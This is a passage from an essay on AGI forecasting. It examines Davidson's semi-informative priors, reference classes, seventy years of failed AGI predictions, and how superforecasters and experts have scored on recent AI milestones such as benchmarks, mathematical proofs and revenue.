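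The estimate also depends on when counting starts. One could start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted machines to do their work. If every year counts equally, this gives about a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036. But an ancient year brought far less technical progress than a modern one. When Davidson weights each year by its progress, the years before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the estimate rises to between 1% and 7%.

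Last, he chooses what counts as a trial, in a way that avoids the fault in the 52% calculation. He counts each 1% increase in the total research done so far as a trial, so a field has to keep growing to produce trials at a constant rate. He then sets the first-trial probability so that, for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, this method gives the same answer as counting years. AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, so AI gets more trials than a typical field. He also tries counting 1% increases in the computing used for the largest training run.

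| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All combined, with some weight on AGI being impossible | 1% | 8% | 18% |

Davidson's way of counting research effort gives about a 3% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from 2021, if that effort grows by 20% a year. The calculation that gave 52% for 2027–2030 assumed the same growth rate.

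He concludes that seventy years of failure can rule out great confidence that AGI is near, but can't by itself justify a tiny probability. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% on these grounds must have thought from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Objections to the report

In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson opens by contrasting papers that state their key assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them throughout. Davidson's central estimate depends on many small judgements, and he acknowledges that he set several of them by intuition.

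A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to the report, called the method "useless", arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI. This seems too harsh. The first-trial probability expresses how long someone would have expected the work to take, and a person can have a view on that without believing that each year of research is literally a random trial.

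The simple version also unrealistically treats the years as independent attempts with equal chances, as if AGI could have arrived in 1957. Davidson addresses this problem, including in a reply to two of his reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He built versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these, the chance of AGI in the early years is almost zero, but after about 50 years the yearly chance is within a factor of two of the simple version's, because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain.

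The answer changes a great deal if somebody does know. Suppose that two separate problems remain, that people have worked on both since 1956, and that progress on one is no evidence about the other. Even Laplace's generous rule then gives 5.3% × 5.3%, or about 0.3%, for solving both by 2030. With three problems it gives less than 0.02%. This calculation puts numbers on Newport's argument that many innovations are missing, and continual learning and data efficiency are natural candidates for the two problems. But the low probabilities depend almost entirely on the assumption that the problems are independent, and a new way of learning from few examples might well help a system learn on the job too. Davidson points out that under this assumption a field that had solved 997 of 1,000 problems would have learned nothing about the last three.

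Another academic reviewer objected to giving a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50%, although a person might bet on them very differently. The reviewer also suspected that ten clever people would think of factors missing from the model, such as a government turning against AI research. Davidson accepted that he had probably left things out.

### What has happened to the inputs since 2021

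AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025. Davidson had calculated in advance that this would lower his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Spread evenly over the eleven years from 2026 to 2036, that is about 1.7% for any four years.

Spending, by contrast, rose much faster than he assumed. He had assumed that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million in his cautious case and $1 billion in his central case. In 2023 Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A year later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion.

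Counting growth in computing instead of years raises the estimate modestly. With Davidson's central settings, a person in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by the time the largest training run used about 10^27 times the computing that one dollar bought that year. GPT-3, in 2020, used between 10^17 and 10^18 times that amount. If the largest run has grown fourfold every year since and continues to do so, the chance of AGI in 2027–2030 is just under 5%. That is more than four times the figure from counting years, but still far below what the AI Futures Project expects.

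Davidson also warned that his near-term figures were too high because they left out the state of AI systems at the time. In 2021, those systems were so far from AGI that a reader could rule out its arrival in the next few years just by looking at them. That is much harder to do with the systems of 2026, so including this evidence would no longer clearly lower the estimate.

### Other reference classes

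Davidson based his first-trial probability on four reference classes, all of which he considers fairly weak evidence. The last column below shows the result of his formula for each figure after 70 failed years.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | AGI in 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | 11 successes, median 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 1.1% to 3.3% |
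| Inventions that transform work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 | Below 2.0% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | About ten, and he expects fewer than 0.5 to succeed per decade | Below 1/100 | Below 2.3% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 solved each year | 1/170 | 1.6% |

**Research goals.** Davidson considers this class the most relevant. But all 11 cases in it succeeded, so the median time to success, 75 years, leaves out every field that is still trying. Taken alone, that median would suggest a first-trial probability of about 1/76. Davidson allows for the missing failures with a cautious figure of 1/300, which gives a field only a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century.

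**Conjectures.** This class has the best data, collected by the research group AI Impacts, but Davidson considers it the least informative because proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI. A rate based on human mathematicians is also out of date, even for mathematics. A mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, 167 years after it was proposed. By then, as Williams notes, AI had already produced a proof for another of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

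**Jumps in economic growth.** The obvious past cases are the farming and industrial revolutions. Two jumps in about 12,000 years is one per 6,000 years, or a chance of less than 0.1% over four years. Davidson uses the same two events but assumes that the chance of a jump in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which is far greater in modern times. This gives him a ceiling of 1/130 a year, about 45 times higher. Economic data don't settle how likely another jump is. American output per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate for 150 years, which counts against a jump, but some models fitted to world output over thousands of years predict much faster growth this century.

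**From first prototype to use.** Ten years passed between the Wrights' first powered flights and the first scheduled passenger service by aeroplane, which began in January 1914. The first nuclear chain reaction took place in 1942, and a reactor first supplied a power grid in 1954. A driverless car completed a desert race in 2005, and Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. If GPT-3 was the prototype of AGI, delays of 10 to 15 years would put AGI between 2030 and 2035. These are again hand-picked successes, however. Physicists produced fusion in the laboratory in the 1950s, but nobody has yet sold electricity from it. The estimate also depends on GPT-3 being a prototype of AGI, which the critics deny.

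### Who gets to choose the class

John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any single thing belongs to countless classes, each with its own frequency. Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics. This works for car insurance, where thousands of drivers share an age and a postcode, but every class narrow enough to be convincing for AGI has only a few members.

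The philosopher Richard Chappell prefers a very narrow reference class. In *The basic argument for AI safety* (2026), he argues that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has already made extraordinary progress that surprised almost everyone, and a fair number of experts think this progress may continue all the way to superintelligence. This is a sensible reason to treat the 2020s differently from the 1970s, but it doesn't give a probability. If the 1960s, 1980s and 2010s also qualify, Laplace's rule gives the present decade a one-in-five chance. If no earlier decade qualifies, the rule gives 50%, which is just its starting assumption. The many earlier experts who expected AGI soon and were wrong form another class.

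Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, thought that much of this argument was not about reference classes. Psychologists introduced the term "outside view" for setting aside the details of a case and looking at the statistics of similar ones, a method that research on forecasting supports. But in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo found that people had come to use the term for at least eight things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias by feel, and finding an idea too weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class; the other methods gained credibility from sharing the name.

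Kokotajlo did not object to reference classes themselves, and gave Davidson's four as an example of using them properly. He wanted people to name the method they were using. One person had told him that people can only use the outside view for AGI takeoff, since nobody has seen it happen. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view works best when there are many past cases to count.

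### Whether extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence

Kokotajlo's complaint is useful for judging the most common argument from priors, which Williams states as extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The principle is sound. For example, moving from a prior of 2% to an even chance takes evidence 49 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Other people can check the 2% if it comes from a class such as Davidson's transformative inventions, but if it comes from a feeling that the claim is crazy, it is what Kokotajlo calls the anti-weirdness heuristic. He accepts that this heuristic has its uses, but nobody has measured how often it is right.

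The right prior also depends on which claim is being judged. Williams separates three: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that systems far more capable than people will quickly follow, and that these systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. The historical record of slow change is most relevant to the third, since electricity took decades to change how people lived after engineers had it working. That record is much less relevant to whether a company can automate its own research. A reader could fairly start with a very low prior for unprecedented economic growth and a considerably higher one for the arrival of the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher.

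Davidson considered whether his method would also give a respectable probability to the philosopher's stone. He thinks not, because the inputs would differ. The search for the stone began much earlier, hardly anyone is still looking, and nothing like the human brain showed that the goal was possible. The earlier start alone makes a large difference. If both goals begin with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a 20% chance of being impossible, the chance of impossibility rises to 30% after 70 years without AGI and to 67% after 700 years without the stone.

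### The 2025 debate over a new method

Bouchard's forecast, which readers debated on an online forum in 2025, tests how low a prior can reasonably go. Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1% and was more than 95% confident of this. These figures are hard to reconcile, because even a 4% chance that a better-informed person would say 10% would contribute 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, which is already more than 0.1%.

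Bouchard's main reason was that LLMs will not lead to AGI, because they learn too inefficiently and cope badly with anything new. If that is right, AGI by 2032 would need a new method, and we can roughly estimate how often those appear. Deep learning took off in 2012, and in 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. ChatGPT came out five and a half years later. Two such methods in the 14 years from 2012 suggest about one more in the next seven. To keep the total below 0.1%, Bouchard would have to give that method less than one chance in a thousand of reaching AGI in time. A low figure is reasonable, since the method might well appear too late or turn out to be no better, but it is hard to see what could justify a figure below one in a thousand.

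Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risk of disaster from AI, offers a check for people who give very small probabilities. Someone who gives an event a 1% probability should think it less than 10% likely that they will ever give it 10%, since otherwise their estimate should already be higher. By the same arithmetic, someone at 0.1% should be at least 99% sure that no news before 2032 will raise their estimate to 10%.

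Some commenters rejected the premise about learning. They argued that AI is so fast and cheap that it could take over most work while learning far less efficiently than people do, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Bouchard replied that driving is routine, yet after many years of work by companies, driverless cars still needed restricted areas and human support, so science and philosophy should be further off still. His argument uses driving as the reference class and assumes that AI finds tasks hard in the same order as people do. Within about a year AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so driving was a poor guide to mathematics, though it may be a good guide to other work in the physical world.

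### Using several classes together

Since no reference class is clearly right, it makes sense to use several and adjust their weights using the record so far. This is Davidson's approach, with a precaution added at the start.

1. List the classes before calculating anything, and include at least one that an opponent would choose.
2. Calculate the chance of the same milestone over the same years from each.
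3. Give each a weight according to how closely its cases resemble AGI in whatever determines how long they took.
4. Multiply each weight by the chance that the class gave to what has happened so far, which is no AGI by the end of 2026. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 100%.
5. Average the forecasts using the new weights, and report the range along with the average.

The table applies this to the three calculations from Laplace's rule and to Davidson's best guess, starting each at 25%.

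| Calculation | Chance it gave to no AGI by the end of 2026 | New weight | AGI in 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, years since 1956 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| Laplace, years since 2012 | 6.7% | 7.5% | 21% |
| Laplace, research effort growing 20% a year | Less than 0.001% | Almost none | 52% |
| Davidson, years since 1956 | 81% | 91% | 1.1% |

The weighted average is 2.6%. The 52% estimate adds almost nothing to it, because anyone who believed that calculation should have expected AGI decades ago. More than half of the average comes from the calculation that starts in 2012, even though it has only 7.5% of the weight. It keeps that much partly because it makes no prediction for the years before 2012, so it loses no weight for AGI not arriving then.

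The most important question is therefore whether to start counting in 2012. A reader who is convinced of that should still drop Laplace's 50% for the first year. Replacing it with Davidson's optimistic 1/50 gives 6% when counting from 2012. Averaging that equally with his best guess, after the same adjustment for the record, gives about 3.5%.

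## What seventy years of failed AGI predictions show

People have predicted dates for human-level AI for nearly as long as they have tried to build it, and every date that has passed was wrong. Critics often cite this record as a reason to dismiss today's forecasts. The record of failed predictions is different evidence from a base rate, which depends only on how long people have tried without success, whether or not anyone made predictions.

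### The famous predictions in their original wording

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They had some evidence. With a colleague they had written a program that found proofs in logic, another program played decent checkers, and a computer in Illinois was composing music in the style of Palestrina. But when Simon delivered the text at a banquet on 14 November 1957, he warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

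No computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, thirty years after the deadline (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). The theorem prediction came true about as late, in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Neither feat needed AGI. Simon came closest to predicting AGI when he said in the speech that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no date for this.

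Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many original texts for Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960, so the deadline was 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This defence is only partly convincing, because Simon was relying on comparative advantage, the economic principle that people keep the jobs in which they are least far behind, even if machines are better at everything. He expected employment to change gradually, but he said machines would be technically able to do any job.

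I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, changed his date several times. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. Good (1962) named 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, within a factor of ten. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years. He gave ranges and probabilities, as forecasters should, but even 2004, the end of his last range, was too early.

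Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in a 1967 textbook that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, he was wrong by 1997. Critics prefer a more extreme quotation from a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. That quotation is too doubtful to count as a failed prediction, because Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Another researcher who had spent time with Darrach said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context, and Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Minsky later recalled that he had thought it would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser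 found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take about ten trillion operations a second. He extended the trend in computer prices and calculated that $10 million would buy that much computing power before 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, attributes to him the words "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010", though this wording is less certain than that of the other quotations. He was right about the hardware. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a computer with roughly the speed he had specified for about $5 million, but it had no humanlike abilities.

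Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a narrower prediction at a 2016 conference. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. According to The New Republic, he then added "It might be 10 years", which many accounts leave out. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates the prediction about reading scans from the advice about training. The advice was clearly bad. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015. Diagnosis takes only about a third of their time, and most AI products for radiology could look for just one condition in one type of image. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton said in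 May 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His ten-year limit ended in late 2026.

### A database of 95 predictions

A handful of famous failures can't show how people usually predict AGI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looks for patterns in 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Two researchers had collected them for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

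Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and, for a probability forecast, the year with a 50% chance. If somebody had predicted a machine somewhat weaker than AGI, or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. This coding can distort individual entries, since it puts "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although people who use these phrases probably mean much the same thing.

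Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) put AGI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that recent predictions probably had the same biases as the failed ones.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument. Good, Moravec, Rodney Brooks and two others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the figures using the forecasters' actual fields.

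| Forecasters | AGI 10–25 years ahead | AGI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The saying that AGI is always twenty years away describes about a third of the predictions, and it fits people working on AGI much better than other AI researchers. Bias or selection may explain the difference. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* (2020) points out that if only the people most optimistic about a field enter it, the field will look too optimistic even if nobody in it is reasoning badly.

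AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cleaned the data by removing duplicates, surveys entered as single predictions, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. After a few additions, 65 predictions remained. People who made predictions before 2000 put AGI about as far ahead as people who made them later, which is weak evidence that new information was not affecting the forecasts much. The exceptions were the six predictions from before 1980, which were all shorter than the median wait of 30 years. That would happen by chance only (1/2)^6, or 1.6%, of the time, so the field's founders do seem to have been more optimistic than later forecasters.

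### Whether people predict AGI within their own lifetimes

Some critics suspect that people predict AGI for just before they expect to die, because they hope it will save them. Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* presents this pattern as a law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had looked at people who predicted that humans would upload their minds into computers, and reportedly found that each expected it at about the time they turned seventy, but nobody kept the data.

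If the Maes-Garreau law held strictly for AGI, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a seventy-year-old a wait of about ten, so age and predicted wait would have a correlation close to −1. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017). Using an earlier version of the same data, Armstrong and Sotala found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law might still hold for uploading, which would save people from death more directly.

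This rules out one kind of wishful thinking but not others. A forecaster might still choose a date about twenty years away because it is close enough to make the work seem relevant but too far away to embarrass the forecaster mid-career.

### Whether the record is a fair sample

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions labels each prediction as either falsified or open, with no label for correct predictions. Its entry for Hinton omits the ten years. It also marks as falsified Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In the same essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, so his range is still open.

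Even careful collections of predictions are biased, because they contain mostly public statements, and people with exciting predictions are more likely to make them in public. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. It is fairer to choose the forecasters before looking at their results, as Luu did by grading the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists.

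The best early evidence of what ordinary researchers expected is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, described in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years and 42% thought it would take longer. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer was fifty years, or 2022, a longer wait than in almost any later survey. The poll also covered far more people than the eleven other pre-1980 predictions in the database. If AGI arrives by 2030, the median answer will have been at most eight years too early, which would be good for a forecast made fifty years ahead.

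Researchers also did not promise AGI continuously. The database has only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three were extrapolated from trends in computing power. The AI boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. Senior researchers were already warning in 1984 that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter".

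Some forecasts put AI milestones too late. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016. They typically expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so in late 2022. They expected AI to start routinely proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals around 2060, and it was proving famous ones by 2026. At least one forecast was too early. The survey's estimate for AI handling telephone banking as well as a person was 2022, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which later graded the milestones, did not count it as achieved.

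Sceptics have also made predictions that failed. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition and that computers cannot have it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Many of the field's optimistic founders had made the same mistake, believing that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought.

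Brooks (2017) observed that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. This was fair at the time, and he used it to argue that AI able to improve AI was a long way off. Nine years later, AI agents were finishing day-long software jobs. A large gap between machines and people is therefore weak evidence that the gap will take a long time to close.

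Other sceptics did well. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Two years earlier he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating might need a computer in which groups of components perform a function together, with no single part responsible. This is a fair description of a neural network, so his specific reason for thinking the existing methods were inadequate turned out to be roughly right.

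### What a repeated prediction is worth

A likelihood ratio can show how much a prediction that AGI is near should change someone's mind. Suppose that prominent researchers would predict AGI soon with 90% probability if it were near, and with 80% probability if it were not. Their prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Someone who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these by 1.125 gives odds of 1 to 8, or a probability of about 11%.

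The second figure is as high as 80% because of the past failures. They show that people often predict AGI soon when it is not near, so another such prediction is only weak evidence that it is. The prediction would be evidence *against* AGI being near only if people were more likely to make it when AGI was far away than when it was near, and the failures give no reason to believe this. With the same figures, an absence of predictions would be more informative. Its likelihood ratio would be 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, which would lower the estimate from 10% to about 5%.

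Failed predictions can still justify some pessimism, because they show that AGI did not arrive in those years and that the field's founders underestimated the difficulty. But a base rate such as Laplace's already counts the years without AGI. Someone who lowers that rate further because Simon was wrong about 1980 is partly counting the same years twice.

A better use of the record is to distrust precise dates. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should greatly increase the uncertainty in any AGI forecast. That means spreading the probability over more years, both before and after the stated date. But critics who cite the record usually move the date only later.

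The figures of 90% and 80% are only illustrative, and the result depends on what one counts as a prediction. *Some* famous researcher will almost certainly say AGI is near, whether or not it is, but a researcher chosen at random is less likely to say so. In the 1972 poll, 27% of respondents said so, when AGI was not near. The third row of the table uses that figure, and the other percentages are assumptions.

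| Evidence | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent researchers predict AGI soon | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 11% |
| Prominent researchers do not predict it | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 5% |
| A randomly chosen researcher expects it within 20 years | 50% | 27% | 1.9 | 17% |
| A measurement that would be unusual if AGI were far away | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |

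Several predictions are stronger evidence than one only if the forecasters reached them separately. Ten independent predictions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would multiply the odds by about 3.2 and raise a probability of 10% to 27%. If the ten forecasters had all read the same report, their predictions would raise it little more than a single prediction would.

### When new measurements make a difference

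As the last row of the table shows, a forecast has to rest on an observation that would probably have come out differently if AGI were far away to overcome the objection that people always say AGI is near. Once other people can examine that observation, the forecaster's enthusiasm and the failures of earlier forecasters matter much less.

Simon's evidence in 1957 did not meet this condition. A program that plays decent checkers could have appeared ten years before AGI or a hundred. Moravec did have a measurement, but computers would have become cheaper at much the same rate whether or not humanlike software was close, so his likelihood ratio was also near 1. A forecaster who presents a chart today therefore also needs to explain what it would look like if AGI were decades away, preferably before the data come in.

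Measurements also give forecasters a chance to learn from their mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research showing that experts judge best when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts. People who predict the date of AGI get almost no feedback, but predictions of a measured step towards it can be checked quickly. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the three groups' median predictions were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. These forecasters learned within three weeks that they had probably expected too little, whereas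 Simon had to wait ten years to see that his predictions had failed.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of experts it reviewed had shortened its estimates of the time left until AGI in recent years. If forecasters always put AGI twenty years away, as the saying goes, those estimates would have stayed the same. The forecasters may be responding to evidence, though a shared change of mood could have the same effect.

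Measurements are most useful for what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money. They are less useful if AGI needs an insight nobody has had yet. Their example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, and in 2012 no one had good grounds for predicting a proof in 2026. But an AI system, Claude, helped find the proof, which the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop proof-checking software, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If AI can keep producing such insights, and keeps improving as companies add computing power and training, some of the ideas that AGI still needs may depend on measurable inputs after all. That is more plausible for ideas that a computer can check, such as proofs, than for a new way of learning, which researchers have to test by training models.

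## How recent AI forecasts have scored, and whose deserve weight

Nobody can grade a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes. But since 2021 forecasters have made many narrower predictions, about things such as test scores, company revenue and mathematical proofs, and enough of those have come due to compare groups of forecasters. Nearly every group underestimated what AI systems could do. The cautious forecasters have been right so far about how much AI would change the economy.

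### Superforecasters and subject experts

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts entered a tournament on risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. One was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

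Three more questions were about standard sets of test problems, called benchmarks, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts put the chances of the results AI later achieved at between 21% and 44%, and superforecasters put them at between 7% and 20%.

On each of the four questions, experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The same improvement in LLMs lay behind all four results, so anyone who underestimated it was likely to miss every time. As evidence that the experts understood AI better, the four results together therefore deserve a ratio closer to that of a single question, perhaps three or four. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence, but multiplying is valid only if the questions are independent.

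The superforecasters' caution also made them more accurate on some questions outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts' error was larger. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple formula that extended the existing trend. A superforecaster's record is evidence of good general judgement, but not of an ability to tell which technology will break the usual pattern.

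Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. In the 2026 survey of the LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster answered 2028 and the median expert 2030. Superforecasters also expected AGI earlier, in 2047, while experts expected it in 2050.

Those two AGI dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. Under that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI before 2040, which makes the overall chance by then about 20%. Without the assumption, their median date falls in the late 2050s. Both figures are approximate, because the medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

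### Mathematics

The largest errors were in mathematics. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when AI will reach various milestones. One milestone is solving a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. VentureBeat reported that the answer in the 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 researchers answered again in December 2024, with a median of about 2054.

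AI solved a Millennium problem 21 months later, in September 2026. Todd writes that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Williams thinks it might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

Researchers with a median forecast of 2054 could still have thought 2026 possible. If someone expects an event to be equally likely in every year and puts the median 29 years away, they give it about a 4% chance of happening within 21 months. Other forecasters were only a little higher. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the paper that introduced LEAP, reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7%. A single surprise at those odds would prove little, but hundreds of solved problems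 within a few months are hard to put down to bad luck.

A few people did predict this kind of progress. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who forecast it in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Test scores and revenue

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, and argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. His review covers the following 18 months and includes the forecasts he made as a member of the LEAP panel. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a separate survey of 421 people, who made predictions around the start of 2025. Most were early in their careers and expected very capable AI soon. The table combines results from both, and adds the LEAP panel's median forecast for a programming test, taken from the Forecasting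 Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | 421 survey respondents | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming | LEAP panel | 14% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
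| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 421 survey respondents | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security contests | 421 survey respondents | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 421 survey respondents | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 421 survey respondents | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
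| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Time horizons followed the same pattern. In the spring, AI reached the horizon of about three hours that the LEAP panel had forecast for the end of the year. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that was on track. Only his revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of the year, may prove too high.

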